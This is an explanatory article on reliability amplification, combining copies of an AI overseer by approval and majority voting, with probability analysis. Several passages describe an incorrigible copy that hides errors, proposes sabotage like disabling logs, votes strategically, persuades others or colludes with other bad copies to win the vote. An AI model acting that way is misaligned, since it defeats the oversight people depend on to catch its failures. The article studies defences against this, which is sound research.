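# Reliability amplification: combining redundant overseers by voting and cross-checking

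## Why would a tree of overseers need protection against rare failures?

Reliability amplification is a proposed technique for supervising artificial intelligence. It uses several copies of the same overseer, which is the person or model whose judgment answers a question or evaluates an AI's behaviour. Each copy is a separate run of the overseer. The copies answer the same question, and a procedure such as a vote combines their answers so that the group fails less often than one copy would. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the technique in October 2016 as one component of a larger plan to build a strong overseer from a very large number of consultations with a weak one. A consultation is one question put to one copy. The plan needs protection against rare failures because a failure that is rare in one consultation is likely to happen at least once across a million of them.

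### Why one overseer may not be enough

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which is some way of telling how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label photographs or demonstrate how to steer a robot. Other tasks are "beyond human scale": no single person can set economic policy well, or take in enough of a large computer network to judge how an AI is defending it. Long-run results, such as several years of economic growth, arrive too slowly to learn from, so developers often settle for a measurable stand-in, which a system can exploit. If the stand-in is user satisfaction, for example, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

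Christiano's plan is to strengthen the overseer instead. *Capability amplification* (2016) describes a procedure that turns a weak question-answerer into a better one by running it many times. The result need not be fast or use little compute. In his example, the question is whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. When asked directly, the weak system replies that it does not know. A person then asks it how to measure solubility, and it answers that solubility is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. In response to two more questions, it answers that a liter of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes from these answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

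### The amplification tree and HCH

The salt question needed one person and three consultations. For harder questions, each copy that receives a subquestion may split it again and consult further copies, forming an amplification tree. The original question is at the root, each node is one copy working on one question, and the answers travel back up until the copy at the root can reply.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit research organisation Ought, describes a more mechanical version. In it, an algorithm may call on workers at most n times, and each worker has 15 minutes per task. A worker asked to compute 351 × 5019 might ask for 300 × 5019 as a subquestion, and a different worker, who sees only that subquestion, computes it. Each worker has a budget of calls and decides how much of it a subquestion may use, which keeps the whole tree within the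 limit.

Without the limit, the tree becomes what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In this idealisation, a person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that same person would with the help of the same machine. Every node in the unbounded tree is therefore the same human. The definition is only useful if the human passes on smaller questions than the one received, because passing every question along unchanged would create an endless chain in which nobody did any work. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a target by defining precisely what one person's judgment would amount to with unlimited help. Christiano argues in *Capability amplification* that, under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges to something very similar.

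Such trees would have to be big. One of Christiano's test cases is writing a very good textbook on general relativity using copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for a single day. Possibly no copy could understand the theory in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who must still write sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano regards this as a hard problem. Whether people can break real intellectual work into such pieces is a separate question from whether the pieces are reliable.

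### Amplification and distillation in turn

Running a full tree for every question would cost far too much, so the plan alternates amplification with distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce what the slow combined system does. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for a human expert H working with several copies of a model X, and their training process repeats four steps:

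1. H receives a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to X one after another, and writes an answer after seeing the replies.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate H's part, that is, choosing subquestions and combining the replies. This spares the human most of the work.
3. The imitator and the copies of X together answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, in a single step.

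At the start X produces noise, so H can answer only what H could have answered alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and the process repeats. Each round adds only one level of splitting, but each copy of X in a later round already approximates a tree from earlier rounds. If all goes well, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H" without anyone having to assemble that team.

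Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The process needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiments show that the training loop can be stable, but not what happens when the overseer at each node is a person or model that occasionally goes wrong. Distillation does not fix this, because a model that faithfully imitates an unreliable tree will be about as unreliable as the tree.

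### Mistakes, and copies that stop helping

A copy can make mistakes while doing its best. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano describes an assistant who buys apples without knowing that the employer prefers oranges. He still counts the assistant as aligned, because he uses the word to describe what the assistant is trying to do, not how much the assistant knows. A copy that miscalculates a product or misremembers a solubility makes the same kind of mistake.

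The more serious case is a copy that stops trying to help. Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it helps the people in charge find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in control of it. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working on a problem together. He expects each to make an honest effort and to help the group notice its errors, but on one day in a million a copy might feel "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". That copy is no longer corrigible, so the others can't count on it to admit an error, and it may be trying to hide one.

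Treating this failure as an event that either happens or does not requires an argument, because values might instead shift slightly at every node, so that no copy fails outright but the tree as a whole still ends up with bad values. Christiano's reply, in *Corrigibility* (2017), is that a corrigible agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's wishes still wants to serve them, so it will welcome correction and build successors that understand the overseer better. He argues that small deviations therefore shrink and only a large one puts the agent beyond correction, which is why he thinks failures can be counted as discrete events. He admits that the argument is "not at all formal". Ordinary mistakes also come in degrees, so counting them requires a line between a harmless slip and an answer bad enough to call a failure.

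### How rare failures add up

Once failures are countable, the arithmetic is short. Let ε be the error rate, the probability that one copy fails in one consultation, whether through a mistake or through incorrigibility. The copy succeeds with probability 1 − ε. If failures strike the copies independently, all N consultations succeed with probability (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, so the probability of at least one failure is

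P = 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>.

If N = 10 consultations each have an independent error rate of ε = 1%, all ten succeed with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.904, and at least one fails with probability 9.6%. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* gives this figure, and Christiano rounds it to 10%. The rounding reflects the rule that P, the probability of at least one failure, is close to N × ε when that product is small. P can never exceed N × ε, even when the failures are not independent.

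If every copy in a tree asks ten subquestions, to a depth of six levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes. The table gives the probability of at least one failure for this tree and for smaller cases.

| Consultations | Error rate 1% | Error rate 1 in 10,000 | Error rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
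| 111 (tree of depth 2) | 67% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,111 (tree of depth 3) | 99.999% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,111,111 (tree of depth 6) | practically 100% | practically 100% | 67% |

An overseer who fails once in a hundred consultations is thus more likely than not to fail somewhere in a tree only two levels deep. Christiano imagines a version of himself who turns incorrigible on one day in a million. If each consultation takes a day, the six-level tree of his copies would have at least one incorrigible member two times out of three. Reducing that risk to 1% would require each copy to fail no more than about once in 110 million consultations. In *Universality and security amplification*, he hopes to improve the rate from one day in a million to one in a billion, which would reduce the chance of a failure anywhere in the tree to about 0.1%.

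About nine-tenths of the nodes in such a tree are on the bottom level, where the questions are simplest. Mistakes may well be rarer there than at the top, so using a single ε for every node is a simplification. It matters less for the kind of incorrigibility Christiano describes, which arises in a copy by chance, whatever the question.

### When one failed node spoils the answer

So far P is only the probability that some node fails. Treating it as the probability of a bad final answer assumes that any failed node spoils the result. This assumption is pessimistic, but the textbook chapter makes it explicitly, and later sections keep it because it simplifies the calculations.

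In Ought's more precise description, a mistake by the root worker makes the overall answer wrong, while a mistake lower down can affect the result if the workers who use it are "not sufficiently careful". Careful workers may catch it. The effect of a mistake also depends on the question. In a long multiplication, one wrong partial product makes the total wrong. In the salt example, a copy that reported 36 grams instead of 360 would make the ratio wrong, but sugar would still correctly come out ahead. If the copy reported 3,600 grams, salt would incorrectly come out ahead.

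This calculation is too pessimistic if only a fraction q of failures reach the final answer. Assuming they do so independently, the probability of a bad answer is 1 − (1 − qε)<sup>N</sup>. If q is 0.1, the six-level tree with an error rate of one in a million gives a bad answer 10.5% of the time instead of 67%. But two more levels would multiply the number of nodes by a hundred and more than cancel the improvement. There is also little reason to expect q to be low for an incorrigible copy, which could choose the wrong answer least likely to attract attention.

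The calculation is also too optimistic in another way, because a tree can go wrong even when no node fails. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each step looks harmless, but together they make the group optimise for a fixed description of the user's values, and the group is no longer corrigible. Ought raises a similar worry about workers who each act sensibly on what they can see while nobody sees the whole. Making the individual copies more reliable would not fix this kind of fault.

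### Redundancy

For failures that begin in a single node, the standard engineering remedy is to run the same computation three times and accept the result that at least two runs agree on. *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, a post on approximating HCH with learned predictions, suggests the same for very large computations of this type, where local errors might otherwise spread. This means taking a majority vote over several answers to the same question instead of relying on one copy. The textbook chapter gives a medical example, in which one language model is run three separate times on a patient's symptoms and a diagnosis is accepted if two runs produce it.

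Extra copies help because one bad answer no longer decides the outcome, even though a failure somewhere in the group becomes more likely. Three copies with an error rate of 1% include at least one failure about 3% of the time, but two seldom fail on the same occasion if their failures are independent. Christiano is optimistic for this reason in *Universality and security amplification*. He thinks a group of sufficiently corrigible agents is very unlikely to contain more than one that has stopped being corrigible.

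The same reasoning doesn't hold when the question itself causes the failure. If an argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the work, it would persuade ten copies too. Christiano calls such an input an attack and treats defence against it as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make a group harder to attack than its members. Even against chance failures, a plain majority vote needs matching answers, and two good answers to an open question rarely match. In his 2016 scheme, three copies therefore talk first and then vote on one another's proposals.

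## How does Christiano's three-copy scheme work?

Christiano published his scheme on 20 October 2016. Three copies of an overseer discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then marks every proposal it finds acceptable. The group takes the action with the most marks. The benefit depends mainly on how often a bad proposal wins when one of the three copies is bad.

### The formal problem

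Christiano states the problem in terms of policies, which are rules that determine what an agent does in response to what it observes. He calls a policy "benign", roughly a synonym for "aligned", only if it is benign on every input. He represents an overseer that occasionally fails as a probability distribution A over policies, and each copy of the overseer is one draw from A.

Suppose A is within a small distance ε of a benign policy. The task is to build a distribution A⁺ that is about as capable as A but whose distance δ from a benign policy is far smaller than ε. The builder may use any number of copies of A and any other available resources, but A⁺ must respond to a series of observations within some time limit, such as a day. Without the capability requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a policy that refuses every request does no harm.

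The distance here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a short list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose a benign overseer would approve a request 70% of the time and ask for more information the other 30%. The real overseer approves it 69% of the time, asks for more information 30% of the time, and sabotages the work the remaining 1%. The differences are 1, 0 and 1 percentage points, so the distance is 1%.

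Christiano simplifies this by assuming that each draw gives a good policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. In the example, 99% of the real overseer's behaviour overlaps with that of the benign overseer and consists only of approvals and requests for information. The other 1% is sabotage. The distance doesn't limit how harmful that 1% can be, so Christiano treats it as adversarial, which also covers milder failures such as honest mistakes.

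The three copies must be sampled separately. When a reader objected that three identical agents cannot be usefully combined, Christiano agreed that the method relies on independence.

Another reader asked what could cause such a failure. A failure triggered by a particular input is a problem for security amplification, but if every copy handles only inputs too simple to trigger a failure, it is unclear why a copy would fail. One possible cause is distillation, because a model that imitates an overseer imperfectly may have a small chance of answering any question badly, even a harmless one.

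### A single decision

For a single decision the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw three copies independently from A.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Ask each copy to propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each copy marks as many of the three proposals as it finds acceptable.
5. Take the proposal with the most marks, choosing at random if several are tied.

Suppose the overseer supervises an AI that defends a computer network, and someone has logged in to an employee's account from an unfamiliar country. One good copy proposes locking the account and phoning the employee. Another proposes forcing a password change and searching the logs. The third copy, which is bad, proposes turning off logging. If the good copies accept each other's proposals and reject the third, each good proposal gets at least two marks and the bad one gets only its author's.

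The two good copies didn't have to agree on which of their proposals was better. If each copy had voted only for its own proposal, the vote would have been a three-way tie, and the group would have switched the logs off one time in three.

If the copies fail independently, the number of bad ones among the three has the following probabilities:

| Bad copies | Probability | Value if ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
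| None | (1 − ε)<sup>3</sup> | 97.03% |
| One | 3ε(1 − ε)<sup>2</sup> | 2.94% |
| Two | 3ε<sup>2</sup>(1 − ε) | 0.03% |
| Three | ε<sup>3</sup> | 0.0001% |

Christiano assumes that the group will choose an aligned action if no copies are bad. If two are bad, he assumes the decision fails, because they can mark each other's proposals and outvote the good copy. This is pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, since two copies that are wrong in different ways won't necessarily support each other. But the pessimism hardly affects the result, because the probability of two or more bad copies is about 3ε<sup>2</sup>, which is tiny when ε is small.

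That leaves the case of a single bad copy. Let q be the probability that its proposal wins. Adding up the cases gives the group's probability of failure:

F = 3qε(1 − ε)<sup>2</sup> + 3ε<sup>2</sup>(1 − ε) + ε<sup>3</sup>.

This expands to 3qε plus terms in ε<sup>2</sup> and ε<sup>3</sup>. The 3 appears because any of the three copies could be the bad one, so a group is about three times as likely as a single copy to contain a failure. The vote therefore improves reliability only if q is below about 1/3. If the group picks a proposal at random, q is 1/3 and F is about ε, the same as for one copy. If q is 0.1, F falls to about 0.3ε. With that q and ε = 1%, the full formula gives 0.32%, so the group fails about a third as often as one copy.

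If the bad proposal never wins, q is 0 and only the ε<sup>2</sup> and ε<sup>3</sup> terms remain, so an error rate of 1% becomes about 0.03%. Christiano describes a reduction to the order of ε<sup>2</sup> as basically the best case. He expects that in practice the group's failure rate will more likely remain proportional to ε, with a constant he hopes can be very good.

### How good the copies' judgment must be

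Christiano hopes that good copies can recognise one another, or recognise good actions, better than chance. He argues that any appreciable advantage over chance would lower the failure rate. The required advantage can be calculated from the voting rules.

Suppose that the bad copy marks only its own proposal, while each good copy marks both its own and the other good one. The good proposals then have two marks each. Let f be the probability that a good copy also accepts the bad proposal, independently of the other good copy. If neither accepts it, the bad proposal has one mark and loses. If exactly one does, which happens with probability 2f(1 − f), all three proposals have two marks and the bad one wins a third of the time. If both do, with probability f<sup>2</sup>, it has three marks and wins outright. Therefore

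q = f<sup>2</sup> + 2f(1 − f)/3 = (2f + f<sup>2</sup>)/3,

and the main term of the group's failure rate, 3qε, is (2f + f<sup>2</sup>)ε.

| Chance that a good copy accepts the bad proposal (f) | Chance that the bad proposal wins (q) | Main term of the group's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.21ε |
| 14% | 10% | 0.30ε |
| 41% | 33% | about ε |
| 50% | 42% | 1.25ε |
| 100% | 100% | 3ε |

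Reaching q = 0.1 thus requires good copies that reject a bad proposal at least 86% of the time. The break-even point is about 59%. Copies that always accept a good proposal and accept a bad one half the time can partly tell the two apart, yet their vote makes the group less reliable than a single copy, because the bad copy votes strategically and never marks a rival. Christiano's expectation is therefore correct only if the advantage shows up in the final choice, with q below 1/3, and a slight edge in judging individual proposals is not enough for that.

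Being too strict also raises the failure rate. If the good copies accept a bad proposal 10% of the time but accept each other's proposals only half the time, q rises from 7% to 18%, and the failure rate rises from 0.21ε to 0.55ε. A good proposal that the other good copy rejects may have only its author's mark, which leaves it tied with the bad one or behind it. The discussion before the vote may help, since a copy can explain why an unfamiliar proposal would work. But it also lets a bad copy try to persuade the others, and a bad copy much cleverer than the others could do a lot of damage that way.

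The vote can be repeated at a higher level, with each group of three acting as a single copy. With q = 0.1 at both levels, nine copies reduce the error rate to about 0.09ε. Six levels at q = 0.1 would achieve the thousandfold improvement that Christiano hopes for in *Universality and security amplification*, because 0.3<sup>6</sup> is about 0.0007, but they would use 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 copies. A single vote would achieve the same improvement only if q were about 1 in 3,000 and a good copy accepted a bad proposal only about once in 2,000 times. The six-level estimate assumes that a failed group is no more persuasive than a failed copy, which is uncertain if the group contains two adversaries working together.

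### Why a sequence of decisions is harder

An overseer often has to make a series of connected decisions. Christiano points out that holding a new vote at every step can fail even when all three copies behave well, because the best way to act may be to form a plan, or "vision", at the start and then follow it.

Suppose three copies are writing a textbook together, one chapter a day. One wants to build the book around geometry, another around experiments with falling objects, and the third around the history of the subject. Each proposes an opening chapter that suits its own plan, and the geometry chapter wins the vote. The next chapter should follow from it, but only the copy that proposed it knows the plan for the rest of the book. If that copy then fails, the other two may be able to tell that its second chapter is bad, but they won't know how to write a good replacement.

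An adversarial copy could exploit this by proposing a good first step. The other copies would have no reason to reject it, so it would win about one time in three, as often as any other proposal. The group would contain a bad copy with probability about 3ε, so it would end up depending on that copy's plan with probability about ε, which is no better than the error rate of a single copy.

Christiano proposes that the copies develop a "consensus" version of their private state, which is whatever a copy carries from one step to the next, such as an outline or a list of approaches it has already ruled out. In the textbook example, the three copies would agree on an outline, the reasons for the order of topics, and the explanations they intend to use later, all before writing the first chapter. If one copy failed, another could continue from the shared notes.

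Besides approving one another's proposals, the copies must be able to produce a shared state that does the same job as any private state one copy could come up with alone. An outline is easy to share, but a sense of which explanation a beginner will understand may be very hard to write down. If the copies can share only what is easy to express, the group may end up with a simpler plan than its best member would have followed alone, which conflicts with the requirement of similar capability. The copies also have to revise the shared state as they work, without letting a bad copy corrupt it. All of this takes time that each copy could have spent on the question itself.

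Agreement matters for single decisions too. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where voting may not help unless the copies can settle on the same good answer.

It would also be enough for two of the three copies to share a plan, provided that the third can judge between them if they later disagree. If the two propose different next steps, one of them may have failed, and neither can settle the matter alone. The third only has to recognise which one is still following the plan honestly, even if it could not carry out the plan itself. The copy it sides with can then continue.

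### The implementation in ALBA

Christiano wrote the approval vote into the code for ALBA, his early design for training an aligned AI system. The function `amplify_reliability` runs the vote, and the larger function `amplify` applies it just before building an HCH tree, so each node of the tree is a group of three copies instead of a single copy. When one group asks a subquestion, another group answers it.

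The code is public in Christiano's *alba* repository, but the accompanying description gives `amplify` as Meta(HCH(A)), without the vote. If R is the vote, the version Christiano described would be Meta(HCH(R(A))).

The code's representation of agents shows why sequences are difficult. An agent has a single method, `act`, which takes an observation and returns an action and a new agent. The new agent holds any memory of the exchange, and the old one does not change. After a vote, the program has one winning action but three new agents, each with its own memory. Keeping only the agent returned with the winning action would reduce the group to one copy, while keeping all three would leave two that remember planning something else.

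Christiano wrote this code to make the proposal precise, with simple stand-ins for the powerful learning algorithms that ALBA would need, so nobody could use it to measure how well the vote works. He warned that the system had "deal-breaking problems" and definitely would not be aligned if someone ran it with powerful AI. He listed these problems in the code, and adding the vote let him move one from "FIXME: will fail" to "TODO: needs improvement".

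One version runs without advanced AI, although Christiano implies that it is hard to get it to do anything. The user plays the human overseer and types commands to view messages, ask subquestions and reply. In place of a learning algorithm, it uses a memoizer, a program that stores each reply and consults the overseer only in new situations. Voting would not help much here, because three copies that received the same message would all get the same stored reply, and a bad reply would win all three votes. For voting to help, a real learning algorithm would have to give replies that vary from one run to the next, and its failures would have to vary as well.

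### The suggestion of a plain majority vote

The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, suggested taking a majority vote inside large HCH-like computations. LessWrong's archive dates her post, *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, to 28 November 2016, more than five weeks after Christiano's. She refers readers to another post for the method, most likely Christiano's, since it fits the description and she thanks him for helping her work through the ideas.

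Taylor's model gives a more concrete account of where the distribution A and its error rate could come from. It describes an AI that predicts how a particular human would answer questions. The AI combines many untrusted predictors and asks the human when it cannot determine which prediction to use. If at least one predictor is right, the AI's final prediction for any question should be within ε, in total variation distance, of a good prediction. This kind of error can occur without a special input to trigger it. Taylor later called this picture "pretty sketchy", partly because it requires ideal reasoning that no real predictor could do.

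In this model, lowering ε through training alone requires the human to answer a number of questions that grows roughly in proportion to K/ε<sup>2</sup>, where K is the number of predictors. An error rate ten times lower therefore takes about a hundred times as many answers. Voting uses more runs of the AI instead, which don't require the human's time.

Christiano told Taylor about another way to deal with rare bad actions. A prediction within ε of the truth may still give a probability of up to ε to something the human would never do. He suggested a stricter rule that limits the AI's probability for any action to 1 + ε times a good predictor's. If ε is 1% and the good predictor gives sabotage a chance of one in a billion, the AI could give it at most 1.01 in a billion. To follow this rule, the AI would, roughly, take the lowest probability any credible predictor gives each action and then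 rescale the results to add up to one. The rule would make rare failures less likely in each copy before any vote.

Each call to Taylor's AI in effect samples a slightly different version of the person it imitates. If the AI does not know Bob's favourite colour, it may answer "blue" once and "green" the next time, whereas the real Bob would give the same answer twice. Taylor thinks people could usually collaborate with such variants of themselves, but the variation limits what a majority vote can do.

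In one of her examples, a human would answer 0 to one question and 1 to another. The AI can predict that the two answers add up to 1 but not which is which, so it answers each question with 0 or 1 with equal probability. When it draws the answers separately, they add up to 1 only half the time. Taking the majority of three draws for each question, or of any larger odd number, does not change this, because the majority is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the AI instead gave the wrong answer 1% of the time, independently on each draw, a majority of three would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

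## How far does voting cut failures when errors are independent?

The result of an approval vote depends on how well the copies judge one another's proposals, but a plain majority vote depends only on how often they err, if the question has a single right answer, such as the value of 300 × 5019. In the best case, all right answers match, the copies err independently with the same probability ε, and the vote-counting program never fails. If that program failed once in a million counts at each node, the six-level tree of 1,111,111 nodes would contain a counting failure two times out of three, however many copies voted.

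Independence here means that one copy's failure does not make another's more likely. Failed copies may still coordinate their answers. Brun, Edwards and colleagues, in *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (2011), analysed voting among untrusted computers on an open network and allowed the faulty machines to collude on the same wrong answer. The formulas below make the same pessimistic assumption that all wrong votes go to one wrong answer, so they cover incorrigible copies that coordinate their votes, as long as the copies are corrupted independently.

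### From three copies to any odd number

A majority of three is wrong if two or all three of the copies are wrong. The probabilities of these two cases are the same as in Christiano's scheme, and they add up to a failure rate of

3ε<sup>2</sup>(1 − ε) + ε<sup>3</sup> = 3ε<sup>2</sup> − 2ε<sup>3</sup>.

At ε = 1% this is about 0.03%, which matches the best case for his approval vote.

For any odd number n of copies, a wrong majority takes at least m = (n + 1)/2 wrong votes. Let C(n, j) be the number of ways to choose which j of the n copies fail. The failure rate is then the binomial sum

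F<sub>n</sub> = Σ C(n, j) ε<sup>j</sup>(1 − ε)<sup>n−j</sup>, with j running from m to n.

For five copies the sum is 10ε<sup>3</sup>(1 − ε)<sup>2</sup> + 5ε<sup>4</sup>(1 − ε) + ε<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.001% at ε = 1%. The first term makes up nearly all of it, because three failures among five copies are far more likely than four.

| Copies voting | Error rate 1% | Error rate 10% | Error rate 40% | Error rate 60% |
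|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.86% | 32% | 68% |
| 9 | 0.0000012% | 0.09% | 27% | 73% |

If each copy errs 1% of the time, each extra pair of copies makes the group fail nearly 30 times less often. If each copy errs 40% of the time, a group of nine still fails more than a quarter of the time, and at 60% the group fails more often than a single copy.

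### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet proved a general result of this kind in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for voters choosing between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter chooses correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties, and approaches 1 as the group grows. For copies of an overseer, p is 1 − ε.

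Adding two copies to a group of three shows why the threshold is one half. The new copies can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both new copies vote with the minority. They turn a wrong result into a right one with probability 3p(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> × p<sup>2</sup>, and a right result into a wrong one with probability 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p) × (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>. The ratio of the first probability to the second is p/(1 − p). At an error rate of 1% (p = 0.99), the extra pair corrects 99 results for every one it makes wrong. At p = 1/2 the two effects cancel, and below one half the pair makes more results wrong than it corrects. The ratio is the same for any odd group, since two new votes can overturn only a margin of one.

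The limit follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, so the majority is almost certain to be right if p is above one half and wrong if p is below it. For this reason, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) describe the theorem in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* as resting on a "knife's edge". When p is only slightly above one half, adding voters improves accuracy slowly. List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* that if each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 55.7% of the time in a group of 51 and 73.7% of the time in a group of 1,001. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 51 voters is right 92.6% of the time.

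Equal votes make sense for copies drawn from one distribution, but not for overseers whose known error rates differ. For independent voters choosing between two answers, the best rule gives each vote the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A voter with a 1% error rate then gets a weight of 4.6 and one with a 10% error rate gets 2.2, so one of the better voters narrowly outweighs two of the worse ones. Ignoring such differences can make the group less accurate than its best member. In an example from Abramowitz and colleagues, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, and a simple majority of them is right 82% of the time.

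### When the wrong answers scatter

The threshold is one half because a question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer, so every wrong vote goes to it. Brun and colleagues compare asking whether 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 with asking what 2<sup>2</sup> is. Every computer that gets the yes-or-no question wrong answers "no", while computers that get the open question wrong may report different numbers. On the open question, 4 could therefore receive the most votes even if most of the computers failed.

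Plurality voting chooses the answer with the most votes, whether or not it has a majority. List and Goodin proved a version of Condorcet's theorem for it. If voters are independent and each is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the group grows. Suppose there are five options, and each voter chooses the right one 30% of the time and the wrong ones 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. List and Goodin found that the right option comes first outright 36% of the time among 11 voters, 65% among 51 and 98% among 301. Voting helps here even though each voter is wrong 70% of the time, well above the 50% limit for a choice between two answers.

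The right answer's margin over the most popular wrong answer still matters. If each voter picks the right answer 34% of the time and each of two wrong answers 33% of the time, the right answer wins outright less than half the time, even with 1,001 voters.

When the overseer is already reliable, scattered errors help mainly by producing ties where matching errors would produce wrong majorities. Suppose three copies with an error rate of 1% answer a question that has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two matching wrong answers outvote a right one about 0.003% of the time. In another 0.027% of cases, all three answers differ, and the program can consult more copies instead of accepting any answer. Adversarial copies that deliberately give the same wrong answer would remove this benefit, so the two-answer formulas are safer for planning.

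### Stopping once a majority is certain

In a vote of three, the third copy can't change the result if the first two agree, so the program needs to consult it only when they disagree. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a full vote of three, and the failure rate stays at exactly 3ε<sup>2</sup> − 2ε<sup>3</sup>. The first two copies disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is 1.98% at ε = 1%, so the program consults an average of about 2.02 copies instead of three.

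Larger votes can stop early in the same way. A vote of nine starts with five copies, and if they disagree, the program consults only as many more as the leading answer needs to reach five votes. At an error rate of 1%, this takes about 5.05 consultations on average. Brun and colleagues call the method progressive redundancy. In their example, the error rate is 30%, a vote of 19 is right about 97% of the time, and stopping early reduces the average number of consultations to 14.2.

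### First to ahead by k

The tie-breaker settles some questions on weak evidence. If the two possible answers were equally plausible at the start, opposing votes cancel out, so a result of two to one gives no more evidence than a single vote. At ε = 1%, the leading answer is then 99% likely to be right, compared with 99.99% after a result of two to nil. Brun and colleagues showed that only the size of the lead matters, whatever the total number of votes, so six votes to none justify the same confidence as 106 to 100.

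This suggests first-to-ahead-by-k voting, in which the program draws answers one at a time and stops when one answer leads every other by k votes. For k = 2 and two possible answers, the votes can be counted in pairs. Both votes in a pair are right with probability (1 − ε)<sup>2</sup>, and both are wrong with probability ε<sup>2</sup>. Otherwise the answers are tied and the vote effectively restarts. The probability of failure is therefore ε<sup>2</sup>/(ε<sup>2</sup> + (1 − ε)<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.01% at ε = 1%. This is a third of the failure rate of the tie-breaker method, and the average number of consultations is 2.04 instead of 2.02.

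The general formula comes from pairing each possible course of the vote with its mirror image, in which every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote becomes right. Suppose the right answer wins with k + b votes against b. That particular sequence of votes has probability p<sup>k+b</sup>(1 − p)<sup>b</sup>, while its mirror image, in which the wrong answer wins, has probability (1 − p)<sup>k+b</sup>p<sup>b</sup>. The first is (p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup> times as likely as the second, whatever the value of b. The overall odds of a right result are therefore also (p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup> to 1, which gives

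probability of success = p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

The number of consultations needed depends on how fast the lead grows. Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of 2p − 1. If p is above one half and the right answer nearly always wins, reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) consultations on average. In the example with a 30% error rate, a lead of four gives the same 97% reliability as a vote of 19, but takes an average of 9.4 consultations.

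### Gambler's ruin and Wald's test

The mathematics is the same as in gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability. Two gamblers start with k coins each, the loser of every round hands one coin to the winner, and play continues until one of them has none left. A gambler who wins each round with probability p ruins the other with the probability given above. *n-Point, win-by-k games* (1989) places this problem in a family of contests won by the first player who has at least n points and leads by at least k. If k = 1, the contest is a best-of series, like a majority vote that stops early. If k = n, it is gambler's ruin. A tennis game lies in between, since winning it takes at least four points and a lead of two.

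The rule is also a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the test compares how probable the results so far would be under two hypotheses, here that answer A is right and that answer B is right. It stops when the ratio of the two probabilities is extreme enough. With p = 99%, each vote for A multiplies the ratio by 99 and each vote for B divides it by 99, so stopping at a fixed ratio is the same as stopping at a fixed lead.

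Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average. So when there are two possible answers, no other way of counting equally reliable, independent votes can match the rule's error rates with fewer votes on average. With more than two answers, several compete at once and no simple exact formula is known. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which applies the rule to language models, therefore calculates for the worst case of a single rival answer.

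The vote can run without an estimate of p, but whoever chooses k needs one to predict how reliable the result will be. The saving is only an average, because a close vote can continue for a long time, and each new round must wait for the last. In simulations by Brun and colleagues with a 30% error rate, tasks took between 1.4 and 2.8 times as long as with a fixed vote whose copies all started together. The delay is smaller for a reliable overseer. At a 1% error rate, four copies started together all agree 96% of the time, which gives a lead of four in the first round.

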